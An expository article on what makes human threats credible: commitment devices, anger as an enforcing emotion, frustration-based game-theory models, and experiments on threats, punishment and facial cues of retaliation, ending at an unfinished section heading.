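# Emotions that make human threats credible and emotions that undo them

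## Why it is hard to make a threat believable

A threat is a stated or implied intention to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. For example, a union may threaten a strike that would cost its own members their wages, or a government may threaten a war that would ruin both countries. A threat is credible if its target expects the threatener to carry it out. Economists and strategists have studied such threats since the 1950s, and much of their work tries to explain how they can be credible. Once the target has defied a threat, the threatener has good reason not to carry it out, because doing so would hurt them too. A target who foresees this has little reason to comply.

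### A game with an empty threat

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, reduce the problem to a two-player game. Player 1 moves first and either shares, which ends the game, or grabs. If she grabs, Player 2 can accept what she has left him or punish her by leaving them both with nothing.

| What happens | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shares | $7 | $13 |
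| Player 1 grabs, Player 2 accepts | $17 | $3 |
| Player 1 grabs, Player 2 punishes | $0 | $0 |

We can predict what two players who care only about money will do by reasoning backwards from the end of the game. If Player 1 has already grabbed, Player 2 can have $3 or nothing, so he accepts. Punishing her would cost him $3 and would not undo the grab. Player 1 can work this out before she moves, so she is choosing between $7 and $17, and she grabs. Game theorists call this outcome subgame-perfect because at every point where a player might have to act, the plan is one that player would want to follow. It is the game's only subgame-perfect outcome.

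Suppose Player 2 speaks first and tells her that he will punish a grab. If she believed him, she would compare $7 with nothing and share, and he would end up with $13 instead of $3. But his threat is empty because it doesn't change the payoffs. She knows that after a grab he would still be choosing between $3 and nothing.

She can be deterred without being certain that he will punish. If she puts the probability of punishment at q and cares about her average winnings, grabbing is worth 17 × (1 − q) to her, which drops below the $7 she gets from sharing once q passes 10/17, or about 59%. Dufwenberg and colleagues also use versions of the game with other stakes, and the threshold is higher where punishing costs Player 2 more. It is about 53% where sharing gives her $9, grabbing gives her $19 and punishment costs him $1. It is about 67% where those figures are $5, $15 and $5.

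Punishing would cost him $3 and her $17, but Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that this comparison mostly doesn't determine whether a threat works. It depends instead on how each player ranks the outcomes and whether the threatener has left himself no choice. In Schelling's example, a man threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. You will give it to him if you know he has arranged to have to do it, exactly as if he had threatened to throw his eggs at you. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa, by contrast, held roughly that a plausible threat hurts the target more than the threatener. Schelling does allow that relative damage can matter when there is some chance of error, because the threatener must then consider what he would lose if the threat were ignored.

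Schelling also separates threats from warnings. Someone who tells a trespasser that they will call the police is giving a warning, because they would want to call anyway. Only a threat, such as saying they will shoot the trespasser, has a credibility problem, because the speaker would usually much rather not do it.

### Binding oneself

The answer that most later work starts from is in Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*: a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In Schelling's phrase, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". (Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled hitting on this in graduate school while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory, and not the book itself.)

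The essay's main example is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so merely insisting on $16,000 convinces nobody. The buyer can instead make an enforceable bet with a third party, losing $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Any price above $16,000 would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth. The buyer no longer has to bluff, because "I won't pay more" is now true.

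Player 2 could use the same trick if he could sign a contract that made him forfeit more than $3 whenever he accepted after a grab. Accepting would then leave him with a loss and punishing would leave him with zero, so he would punish. If Player 1 knew about the contract, she would share, and he would never have to pay.

A commitment device is anything that makes a person later carry out what they would otherwise prefer to drop. Contracts like these are one kind, but Schelling points out a weakness in them. The third party in the house example collects nothing if the sale closes at $16,000, so the seller can offer them a modest sum to cancel the bet and then bargain as before.

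Reputation can make a threat believable without a written commitment. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small claim more convincingly than a private citizen can, because the company has future claims to consider. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) says this requires that the parties care enough about the future, that they expect to deal with one another for a long time, and that a reputation earned in one dispute carries over to others. Slantchev thinks these conditions are hard to meet. The forum post *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* adds that a successful threat never has to be carried out, so four successful threats give no evidence about the fifth, whereas four kept promises do. Schelling's partial remedy is to break a large threat into small ones, so that the first few transgressions give the threatener a low-stakes chance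 to show that the rest of the threat is real.

Burning bridges means removing the tempting option. Cortés beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat, and a driver who is visibly going too fast to stop cannot give way, so the other driver must. Delegation leaves the option in place but gives the decision to someone who will not be tempted by it, such as an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. One of Schelling's examples is giving sadists the authority to punish. A person can go further and give the decision to a machine or a program, so that no human choice remains.

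Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, names four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener: bind yourself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational for you, or appear irrational. Ellsberg adds that some threateners, such as Hitler, appear irrational because they are. Schelling had already imagined a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling also mentions that a threatener might pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the damage to himself, but thinks this option is mostly open to people who really are vengeful. Slantchev recounts that President Nixon wanted the Soviets and the North Vietnamese to believe he was out of control and might use nuclear weapons, but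 the pretence did not work.

Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, treat real emotion as a way to commit to a threat, like the contract and the burned bridge. A seller in an uncontrollable rage has, in effect, committed to wrecking the deal if the price is too low. On their account, Schelling invented a theory of human emotions by accident, and the economist Robert Frank developed it decades later in *Passions Within Reason*. Frank argued that natural selection shaped passions such as rage to work as internal commitment devices. In the deterrence game, if a grab makes Player 2 angry enough that hurting Player 1 is worth more than $3 to him, he will punish her even without a contract or an audience to hold him to it. Dufwenberg and colleagues built a formal model along these lines and tested it by having people play the game for money.

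### The threat and its execution come at different times

A threatener's interests change once someone defies the threat. Before Player 1 moves, Player 2 wants to be bound to his threat, because he gains an extra $10 if she believes it. After she has grabbed, he wants to be free of it. Execution, the infliction of the threatened harm, comes only at this later point. Schelling describes an interval between a threat's failure and its fulfilment when the threat no longer serves its purpose and the commitment is the threatener's only remaining reason to carry it out. Both sides would then gain from undoing the commitment, but they may fail to, because the ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes and they disagree about which to choose.

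A threatener carries out a threat only when it has failed. Slantchev contrasts this with promises, whose makers have to give something up when the promise succeeds. Schelling's version is that the more certain a threat is to be carried out if it is defied, the less likely it is to be carried out at all.

This makes binding oneself a gamble. Suppose that in the deterrence game Player 2 is firmly bound and Player 1 heeds his threat with probability p. He gets $13 × p on average, compared with a certain $3 without the commitment, so binding himself gives him more on average whenever p is above 3/13, or about 23%. Committing himself can therefore be the better choice even if he expects her to defy him most of the time, although each time he had to punish her he would be $3 worse off than if he had let it go.

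A threat can fail in several ways. The target may not know about the commitment, as in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviets build a doomsday machine that goes off automatically but don't tell the Americans. She may have committed herself first, which locks them both into a result that neither wants. She may have made herself impossible to reach. Or she may already have done what the threat was meant to prevent, which Schelling calls the best defence.

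An emotion can affect whether someone carries out a threat only if he feels it at that point or its effects have lasted until then. Player 2's fury when he makes the threat helps him as evidence of how he will behave after a grab. If the fury has worn off by then, he is back to choosing between $3 and nothing.

### Defending and extorting

The payoffs do not settle whether Player 2 is protecting a fair share or extorting money. Participants in the experiment saw options marked with letters, with no mention of grabbing or punishing, and the $13 could be described as rightfully Player 2's or as never his.

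A defensive threat tells someone to refrain from a wrong. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein, 2022) gives the example of the old common law, which let an official or a citizen use deadly force against a suspected felon who had been warned and ignored a command to stop. The US Supreme Court has since narrowed the rule to officers with probable cause to believe that the suspect endangers others. An extortionate threat demands that someone give up what is rightfully theirs to avoid being made worse off. *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* (Shavell, 1993) groups blackmail with robbery because the offender puts a person in a compromising position and threatens to make it worse unless paid. In a milder example from Schelling, two countries are negotiating over tariffs on cheese and cars, and one threatens a purely punitive tariff on something else.

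Deterrence and blackmail involve similar incentives, and Ellsberg treats them as the same art of coercion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likens the payoffs of extortion to those of ordinary trade, since both parties prefer some payment to the execution of the threat. Extortionists also have the same trouble being believed as people who make threats to deter. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) modelled a threatener who can make no binding commitment, and found that a threat cannot extract any money if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. If the threatener would enjoy carrying it out and the number of periods is fixed, the victim pays nothing and the threatener goes ahead. When there is no fixed end, a stream of payments can keep such a threatener waiting for the next one.

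A person defending their rights and an extortionist are probably less alike emotionally. Someone whose rights have just been violated has reason to be angry, while an extortionist who has been refused may only be disappointed. The person on the receiving end can also be angry. When Schelling explains why the buyer's bet forces the seller to take $16,000, he makes one exception, for a seller who is enraged and withholds the house out of spite.

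### The ultimatum game

The standard laboratory tool for studying this problem is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and if they reject it, both get nothing. The deterrence game is close to an ultimatum game with only two possible offers, in which the generous offer is accepted automatically.

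Reed and DeScioli report as a common finding that responders frequently reject offers of less than half, even when they have made no threat beforehand. Reasoning backwards, as before, predicts instead that a responder who cares only about money will take any positive amount, so the proposer will offer next to nothing. Such a rejection is costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce someone else's. If you offer me $2 out of $10 and I refuse, I give up $2 to deprive you of $8.

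So responders already have some credibility before they say anything, and proposers who know this have reason to offer more than a token. The rejections could come from anger or from a dislike of unequal outcomes, and these motives can lead to different choices. *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) studies bargains in which one side has to invest before bargaining begins. Its model implies that fair-mindedness makes threats to punish unfairness less credible, because an investor who rejects a poor offer bears the whole loss while the other side loses nothing, which is more unequal than the poor offer. In the ultimatum game, a rejection leaves both players with nothing, so the same dislike of inequality favours punishing.

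Schelling and later Frank argued that some feelings, especially anger and vengefulness, act as enforcing emotions. They make a person more likely to carry out a threat that has been defied, which makes the threat more believable beforehand. Other feelings, such as compassion, can act as dissolving emotions, and so can the fading of anger. These make the person less likely to carry out the threat. Whether a given emotion enforces or dissolves a threat may depend on the case.

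## How anger makes a threat worth carrying out

Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) gives the example of a stolen $200 briefcase that its owner can recover only by spending a day in court, which costs $300 in lost earnings. An owner who cares only about money will let it go, and a thief who knows this can steal it safely. But an owner would sue if the theft made them angry enough to accept a net loss of $100 to see the thief convicted. A thief who knows the owner's temper leaves the briefcase alone, so the owner never has to go to court.

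The economist Jack Hirshleifer had already made the general argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). If anger makes people respond to an injury more harshly than self-interest would dictate, or gratitude makes them return a favour more generously, others have a reason to avoid injuring them or to do them favours. The emotion thus makes the threat or promise more credible.

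Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, separated the affections, which are settled goodwill or ill will towards a particular person, from the passions, which respond to what that person does. Either can induce a selfish person to cooperate, within limits. But hatred strong enough to make someone attack you whatever you do gives you no reason to comply, whereas anger at an offence leaves you the option of not offending. Goodwill can fail too, as with Hirshleifer's example of King Lear, who gives his kingdom to his daughters and then discovers how they mean to treat him. Lear has given up the chance to respond after they have acted. Player 2 in the deterrence game still has that chance, so his temper matters.

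A far-sighted owner could work out, without anger, that suing one thief will discourage the next. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's explanation of why people need anger, which is that they give too much weight to immediate losses and too little to later benefits. An impatient owner won't sue, because the day in court comes first and the reputation it earns comes later. Anger is also immediate, and can outweigh the burden of going to court. Frank suggests that natural selection left the impatience in place and added emotions that counteract it.

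Collins admires the book but thinks Frank underrates calculation, since people also adjust their behaviour to the chance of being caught. Collins also suspects that emotions are easier to fake than Frank allows, which would make it harder to recognise a vengeful person in advance.

### A kidnapper who may lose his temper

The game theorist Reinhard Selten put anger into a formal model of kidnapping in 1977. A kidnapper demands a ransom D and the hostage's family offers C. Killing the hostage brings the kidnapper no money and a heavier sentence if the police catch him. A kidnapper who stays cool would therefore take whatever the family offers, and a family that knows this will offer next to nothing. Selten supposes instead that the kidnapper may kill in anger, and that the chance of this rises as the offer falls short of the demand. The simplest rule of this kind is a straight line:

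chance of killing = a × (1 − C/D)

Here a is the chance that he kills the hostage if the family offers nothing.

Suppose that a is one half, that the family regards the hostage's death as equivalent to losing $900,000, and that the police have no chance of catching the kidnapper. If he demands $300,000, the family minimises its expected loss by paying in full. If he demands $600,000, it does best to offer only $150,000 and accept a 37.5% risk that he kills the hostage, so doubling the demand halves what he gets. In general, if w is the loss the family equates with the hostage's death, the most he can get is w × a/(1 + a), which he gets by demanding exactly that sum. Even if a is only one tenth, he can get about $82,000, whereas a kidnapper whom the family knows to be perfectly calm gets nothing.

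So a threat can bring in money even if the threatener will probably not carry it out. But in this model the kidnapper's anger depends only on how the offer compares with the demand. A kidnapper who demands a billion dollars as an opening bid, hoping for a small fraction of it, is as dangerous after a low offer as one who expected the whole billion. That seems wrong, because people are usually angrier about losing something they expected to have.

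### Frustration and the price of revenge

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, made anger depend on expectations. They quote the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz on people who never expected to reach their goal: "Their hopes are not dashed if they have no hopes." They started from the frustration-aggression hypothesis, which the psychologist John Dollard and colleagues proposed in 1939. Selten discussed this hypothesis in 1978, in connection with a game much like the deterrence game, but did not model it.

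In their model frustration is an amount of money. It is the payoff a player expected at the start minus the best payoff he can still expect to get, or zero if that difference is negative. A frustrated player then chooses whatever gives him the highest value of

own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money

where θ (theta) measures how sensitive he is to anger. The last term makes the other player's winnings unpleasant to him, and the more frustrated he is, the more unpleasant they become.

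In the deterrence game, sharing gives Player 1 $7 and Player 2 $13, while a grab that Player 2 accepts gives them $17 and $3. If Player 2 was sure that Player 1 would share, he expected $13. After a grab he can get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, to him, and punishing is worth zero. He punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018.

Punishing costs Player 2 $3 and Player 1 $17, so he pays about 18 cents for each dollar she loses. When his frustration is 10, a θ of 0.018 is just high enough to make him willing to pay that. He would punish her even if they were never going to meet again, because he isn't trying to teach her a lesson for next time.

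If Player 2 had instead expected the grab all along, his frustration would be zero, because he expected $3 and can still have $3. He would accept, however irritable he is by nature. The game therefore has two equilibria, or combinations of plans and correct beliefs that neither player wants to abandon. In one, Player 1 shares because Player 2 would punish a grab, which requires θ to be above 3/170. In the other, she grabs and he accepts, which is possible at any θ. Whether he would carry out the threat therefore depends on his expectations as well as his temper.

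This also distinguishes the theory from a simple dislike of inequality. Someone who punishes a grab because he dislikes inequality would do so whatever he had expected, while an angry Player 2 cares about what he expected and what Player 1 could have given him. If he thought there was a 50% chance that she would share, and meant to accept if she didn't, then he expected $8 and a grab frustrates him by 5. The sensitivity he needs to punish her is then twice as high, about 0.035.

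His anger also depends on his own plan. If he plans to punish a grab, he expects less from the game than if he plans to accept it, so a grab disappoints him less. Planning revenge therefore makes him a little less inclined to take it, a slightly strange result that Battigalli and colleagues point out. The effect disappears if he is certain that she will share.

A person can be frustrated when nobody is at fault, and Battigalli and colleagues consider several ways to model this. In one example, Andy, a handyman, hits his thumb with a hammer and can take it out on his apprentice, Bob, who did nothing. Andy may do so if anger spills over onto whoever is there, but not if people direct their anger only at whoever caused the frustration. Both assumptions give the same results in the deterrence game because Player 1 is the only other player.

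Threats can lose their credibility if people blame others only for what they meant to do. Suppose Player 2 was certain that Player 1 planned to share, and then she grabs. In the kind of equilibrium that Battigalli and colleagues use, he never changes his mind about her plan, so he has to conclude that the grab was a slip. He doesn't blame her for a slip, so he accepts, and his threat isn't credible. They call this feature of the equilibrium questionable. A real Player 2 would probably conclude that he had been wrong about her.

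### Why a believed threat feeds itself

Suppose that, before any messages, Player 2's θ is 0.03 and he thinks Player 1 has a 30% chance of sharing. If he plans to accept a grab, he expects $6 on average, and a grab frustrates him by 3. Accepting is then worth 3 − 0.03 × 3 × 17, or about 1.5. This is more than zero, so he accepts.

Now he sends her a message that he will punish a grab, and he thinks she believes it. He therefore raises his estimate of the chance that she will share to 70%, so he expects $10. The same grab now frustrates him by 7, and accepting is worth 3 − 0.03 × 7 × 17, or about −0.6, so he punishes. The threat did not change the payoffs, but it raised his hopes, and that makes him want to carry it out. If Player 1 understands this, she has good reason to believe him, and her belief helps make the threat true.

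Dufwenberg and colleagues formalized this by adding an opening move in which Player 2 either threatens or stays silent. If he is prone enough to anger, there is an equilibrium in which he threatens and Player 1 shares. In that equilibrium, if he had stayed silent, she would have grabbed and he would have let her. This requires Player 2 to measure his loss against what he expected after the message, just before the grab, rather than what he expected at the start of the game.

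Dufwenberg and colleagues also looked at whether a threat could backfire by making Player 1 angry. Suppose she was counting on $17 and the message convinces her that she can get no more than $7. She is now frustrated, and if her own θ is above 7/130 (about 0.054), she would rather grab and leave them both with nothing. They prove that this cannot happen in an equilibrium where the players don't randomise. Player 2 would foresee her reaction and expect to get nothing. Having $3 within reach after the grab would then be better than he expected, so he would accept it. The proof assumes that players predict each other correctly, so it doesn't rule out a backfire between strangers who have just met.

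Battigalli and colleagues show that when nobody randomises, no one gets frustrated in equilibrium, because everyone expects what happens. They also show that an anger-prone second mover never earns less in equilibrium than one who cares only about money. That second result covers a single game in which the first mover knows how angry the second can get, so it leaves open whether vengeful people do better over a lifetime. When a real second mover punishes, at least one player has usually misjudged the other.

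### What people did when they could threaten

Dufwenberg and colleagues ran their experiment at Virginia Tech with 294 participants. Each person played as either Player 1 or Player 2 for all 20 rounds, with a random partner each round. In half of the 16 sessions, Player 2 could send Player 1 a free-form message of up to 140 characters. The researchers also varied the stakes and used a longer version of the game in half of the rounds. In that version, Player 1 had to grab twice before Player 2 could respond, and Player 2 could send a message only after the first grab. Each participant received their winnings from one randomly chosen round.

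Player 2 decided whether to punish only after Player 1 had grabbed. Many experiments collect more data by asking people in advance what they would do, but if anger arises only after a disappointment, those people aren't angry yet. The researchers also asked both players how likely each move was, including their own, and in the message sessions they asked again after the message. They paid everyone a flat $5 for answering and let them pledge to answer as well as they could. Paying for accuracy might have tempted people to act in ways that made their predictions come true.

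Across both versions of the game, Player 1s shared 40.8% of the time without messages and 58.2% of the time with them. Messages raised Player 2s' earnings, lowered Player 1s', and increased their combined earnings by $1.05. The results for the short version are below. Player 2 always gets $10 more when Player 1 shares than when he accepts a grab, so a Player 2 who was certain that Player 1 would share is equally frustrated by a grab at all five stakes. But punishing costs him more in some games than in others.

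| Sharing gives (Player 1 / Player 2) | Accepting a grab gives | θ needed to punish | Player 1 shared: no messages / messages | Player 2 punished a grab: no messages / messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 / $11 | $19 / $1 | 0.005 | 68% / 85% | 65% / 50% |
| $8 / $12 | $18 / $2 | 0.011 | 65% / 75% | 48% / 50% |
| $7 / $13 | $17 / $3 | 0.018 | 35% / 63% | 38% / 31% |
| $6 / $14 | $16 / $4 | 0.025 | 14% / 35% | 23% / 24% |
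| $5 / $15 | $15 / $5 | 0.033 | 8% / 25% | 8% / 20% |

Player 2s punished less often when punishing cost them more. The model predicts this, but so does any theory in which people dislike losing money.

The researchers read the messages and classified 54% of them as threats, meaning that they conveyed an intention to punish. Threats became more frequent until about halfway through the session. In the short games, Player 1s shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% of the time after any other message. When Player 1s grabbed instead, Player 2s who had made a threat punished 59 times out of 137 (43%), while those who had written something else punished 18% of the time. In the longer games, these punishment rates were 43% and 23%.

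People who had made a threat were more than twice as likely to punish in the short games, but when Player 1 defied a threat, Player 2 carried it out only 43% of the time on average and otherwise took the money. Sharing starts to pay for Player 1 at a rate of 53% to 67%, so at the average rate grabbing was usually the better choice.

Defied threats may be an unusual sample, though, since Player 1s may have heeded the threats that looked most serious. The players' estimates avoid this problem because the researchers collected them in every short game, whether or not Player 1 grabbed. In sessions with messages, Player 1s put the chance of punishment at 0.60 on average, while Player 2s planned to punish with a probability of 0.45. These averages cover all messages, including those that weren't threats. Without messages, the figures were closer, at 0.41 and 0.38. Allowing messages therefore raised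 Player 1s' estimates more than twice as much as it raised Player 2s' planned probability of punishing. Much of the deterrence seems to have come from Player 1s overestimating how vengeful their partners were.

### Did threatening make people punish?

Player 2s chose whether to threaten, so the gap between 43% and 18% doesn't show that threatening made anyone more likely to punish. Perhaps the people who were going to punish anyway also tended to say so, while the others wrote something friendly. If that is all that happened, the messages would separate likely punishers from the rest without changing how many Player 2s punished overall.

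The overall punishment rates fit that explanation rather well. Player 2s punished 30.25% of grabs without messages and 30.30% with them, and the difference was not significant in any of the ten games. If threats had made people angrier when their partners defied them, we might expect more punishment in the sessions that allowed threats.

Dufwenberg and colleagues reply that these rates count only rounds in which Player 1 grabbed, and that messages changed which rounds those were. If Player 1s were good at telling which Player 2s would punish, they would have shared with them and mostly grabbed from those less inclined to punish. Player 2s' plans aren't affected by this selection, and they planned to punish more often in the sessions with messages (0.45 against 0.38 in the short games). This is some evidence that messages made people more willing to punish, but the change is small.

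The researchers also asked participants about their attitudes at the end. Player 2s who had sent more threats said they were more willing to punish unfair treatment and had less faith in other people's good intentions. This looks like self-selection, but the experiment may also have changed their attitudes. Player 2s in the sessions with messages said they were more willing to take revenge than those in the other sessions, even though nobody had chosen which kind of session to attend. Spending an hour making threats and seeing people ignore them might make people feel more vengeful.

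Comparing the same person across rounds would help, because a person's general temper wouldn't vary between them. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe one of their statistical models as this kind of comparison, and in it threatening raises the odds of punishing by a factor of about 3.4. But a standard model of that kind drops anyone who always or never punished, and theirs keeps every observation, so it may control for differences between people less well than they say. Even a proper comparison couldn't rule out that people threaten in the rounds when they already feel like punishing. An experiment could address this by randomly choosing whose threats to deliver.

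These figures come from a February 2025 working draft that still contains the researchers' notes to one another. In its abstract, they wrote that threats lead to more costly punishment. In the abstract for a May 2026 seminar in Amsterdam, Dufwenberg and colleagues describe a "dynamic" model of anger, in which threats become credible as expectations change, but they report no results.

### Is it the disappointment that does it?

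If the theory is right, Player 2s who expected Player 1 to share should be more likely to punish a grab. Someone who cares only about money, or only about inequality, has no reason to consider his earlier expectations once Player 1 has grabbed. In the experiment, Player 2s who had put a higher probability on sharing were more likely to punish a grab, both with and without messages. This is probably the study's best evidence that frustration causes punishment.

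However, taking Player 2's expectation of sharing into account only reduces the estimated effect of having made a threat on punishment from 1.23 to 1.04 (on the scale of a logistic regression). The effect disappears only when the analysis also includes how likely Player 2 had said he was to punish, which isn't surprising, because a stated plan to punish is close to the thing being explained. People might carry out threats partly because they want to be consistent, as Ellingsen and Johannesson supposed in their model of bargaining, or because they resent someone ignoring them.

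The evidence about anger itself is thinner. At the end of the session, Player 2s rated how angry a grab made them on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 4.6 in the short games and 5.4 after the second grab in the long ones. Those who gave ratings above 5 punished more often, and those who had mostly sent threats reported slightly more anger than the others. But because the ratings came after the games, people who had punished a lot might have reported more anger to make sense of their choices.

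Other researchers have measured feelings closer to the event. In *Anger and Gender*, an online experiment in Italy, 597 people trusted a partner with money and then had a chance to punish. Those whose partners let them down reacted with strong negative emotions, above all anger. Battigalli (2025) lists further support in a set of lecture slides, *Threats and Anger*. Pillutla and Murnighan found in 1996 that responders' anger predicted rejections in the ultimatum game better than how unfair they thought the offer was. In later experiments that varied what responders expected to receive, those who expected more rejected more often. Outside the laboratory, Card and Dahl found that reports of domestic violence rose when local football teams unexpectedly lost. That finding fits frustration well, though angry people don't always hurt the person who disappointed them.

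Battigalli also mentions an experiment by Persson in which people who lost money through bad luck didn't behave as the simplest version of the model predicts. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), an earlier draft of the same study, describes these participants as reacting emotionally but not acting on it, which fits the versions of the model in which anger depends on having someone to blame. Battigalli, who worked on an ultimatum game experiment with Aina and Gamba, reports that the model fits men better and that anger at unfairness explains women's behaviour better. The 2019 draft, which summarises an earlier version of that experiment, reports the opposite.

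The 2019 draft also reviews other experiments on threats. Croson and colleagues found that ultimatum game responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher ones, and were more likely to reject the low offers they got. Masclet and colleagues let people threaten those who contributed too little to a common fund, which raised contributions, but the threats became less effective with repetition. Participants in Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment made nine threats. In five cases the threatener had to decide whether to carry out the threat, and only one did. Five cases are too few to say much about the true rate, but here too most threateners backed down.

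Aina, Battigalli and Gamba ran the most direct test of whether anger has to be felt in the moment. Some responders reacted to an actual offer, while others said in advance what they would do with each possible offer. High expectations led responders to punish greedy offers when they faced a real one, but made no such difference when they decided in advance.

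## How others can tell who will retaliate

If the thief in Frank's example didn't know about the owner's temper, he would take the briefcase, and the owner would sue and end up $100 poorer than a calmer victim. So a hot temper deters people only if they can detect it beforehand and it is hard to fake. If calm people could easily look just as vengeful, they would, and the look would no longer help anyone predict who will retaliate.

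*Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) describes people who react to bad treatment with costly retaliation as having an "angry button". Such people are hard to spot because they get angry only after being provoked, so anyone thinking of cheating them has to judge from a calm face. Van Leeuwen and colleagues expect people to be able to do this, but imperfectly. If nobody could tell who would reject a low offer, rejecters would get the same offers as everyone else, earn less, and eventually die out. If everybody could tell, people who accept low offers would get the worst ones, and their numbers would shrink instead. Both kinds of people exist, so people can probably tell them apart only some of the time.

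An angry look can influence people even when they misread it, so experiments need to show both that people respond to signs of anger and that those signs predict retaliation.

### An angry face behind a doubtful demand

Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested whether an angry face makes a threat more believable in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014). They recruited 870 people online for an ultimatum game over $1.00. Before making an offer, each proposer watched a short clip of the responder's face, either neutral or angry, and read the responder's demand for 50% or 70% of the money. The same actress played every responder.

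Responders often reject offers of less than half, so proposers had good reason to believe the demand for 50 cents. It is harder to believe that someone would turn down 50 cents because they wanted 70. A proposer choosing between those two offers earns more on average by offering 70 cents only if the chance that the responder will reject 50 is above 40%.

Proposers offered more on average to an angry-looking responder when she demanded 70%, but her expression made no difference when she demanded 50%. Reed and DeScioli conclude that the anger made a doubtful threat more credible, since an angry face that swayed proposers in some other way should have raised offers in both cases. This isn't quite conclusive, because a proposer who already plans to give 50 cents has no reason to add more, however intimidated they feel.

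Reed and DeScioli dealt with a similar objection more directly in an experiment on sadness. Participants had 90 fish each, worth one cent apiece, and a partner who claimed to have lost an equal catch in a storm. They sent the partner about 17 fish if she looked sad and about 11 if her face was neutral. When the experimenters confirmed that she really had lost her fish, looking sad no longer helped her. An equivalent test for anger would be to tell proposers that the responder would certainly reject anything below 70%, and see whether the angry face still raised offers.

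One result fits the theory less well. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, the angry clip also raised offers when the researchers said that it showed a "typical responder" rather than the proposer's own partner. Perhaps proposers took the clip as information about responders in general, or perhaps an angry face makes people more generous without their thinking much about what their own partner will do.

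Van Leeuwen and colleagues object, more basically, that the actress never had to decide whether to reject anything. The experiment shows that looking angry can help, but it can't show that people who look angry carry out their threats.

### Photographs taken before the game

Van Leeuwen and colleagues photographed 131 students at Tilburg University, all with neutral expressions, before telling them anything about the game. Each student then played as a responder in an ultimatum game over €9, in which the proposer could offer €2 or €5 and keep the rest. Everyone offered €5 accepted it, while 20 of the 69 students offered €2 rejected it.

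In Amsterdam, 304 other people then looked at pairs of photographs or silent videos. Each pair showed one person who had rejected €2 and one who had accepted it, and the observers tried to pick out the rejecter. They earned €5 for each correct answer in four randomly chosen trials. Observers who saw photographs were right 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, or about one extra correct answer in every 20 pairs. In its abstract, the *Management Science* version of *Predictably Angry* reports that observers did 10% better than random guessing, which is presumably the same gap expressed as a proportion of 50%.

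Observers who watched videos were right only 51.7% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that the extra information in the videos led observers to use irrelevant cues.

Observers did better when a pair of photographs included one of the seven rejecters with the highest anger scores, choosing correctly 61.8% of the time. But the researchers had measured anger directly for only 25 of the 69 responders, using software that analyzes facial expressions in webcam footage. They estimated the rest with a statistical model based mainly on how asymmetric the person's face was. Observers also tended to pick the more asymmetric face, so the 61.8% may mostly reflect how well they spotted rejecters with asymmetric faces. Among the 25 people the software measured, the six rejecters looked angrier on average than the accepters, but the difference was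 not significant.

An observer who always chose the more asymmetric face would have been right 69% of the time. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that asymmetry may reflect developmental problems that also weaken impulse control, though they say the mechanism is unclear. The result could be partly luck, because there were only 20 rejecters and several facial traits to choose from, but their pilot experiment found a similar pattern.

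The same responders also played a version of the game in which they said in advance which offers they would accept. Observers trying to identify the people who would have rejected €2 in that version were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. So observers could not tell from the faces what people decided calmly. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba found a similar difference between real offers and advance decisions.

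Even with the real offers, a proposer could do little with this much information. In the Tilburg game, offering €2 pays better than offering €5 unless the chance of rejection is above 3/7, or about 43%. Only 29% of responders rejected €2. Suppose a proposer could classify each responder correctly 55% of the time. This is generous, because choosing between two faces is easier than judging one alone. Responders who looked like rejecters would then reject €2 about 33% of the time, or about 40% if the proposer were right 62% of the time. Both rates are below 43%, so a proposer who cared only about money would still offer everyone €2, and responders would not benefit from looking like rejecters. If proposers could choose any amount, the information might be worth a few more cents to the responder.

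Van Leeuwen and colleagues point to evolutionary models in which even a weak ability to detect who will retaliate can have large effects. In one, proposers in an ultimatum game sometimes learn which offers a responder has accepted before, and this is enough for fair behaviour to evolve. But information about past behaviour is a kind of reputation, and may be much more reliable than facial cues.

Jaschke and colleagues showed proposers photographs of responders and recorded what they offered. Trustworthy-looking responders got higher offers, although they didn't demand more than others. Dominant-looking responders were willing to accept less, but proposers didn't adjust their offers for them. The responders had stated their minimum in advance, so we can learn little from the experiment about anger in the moment.

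### Strength or resolve

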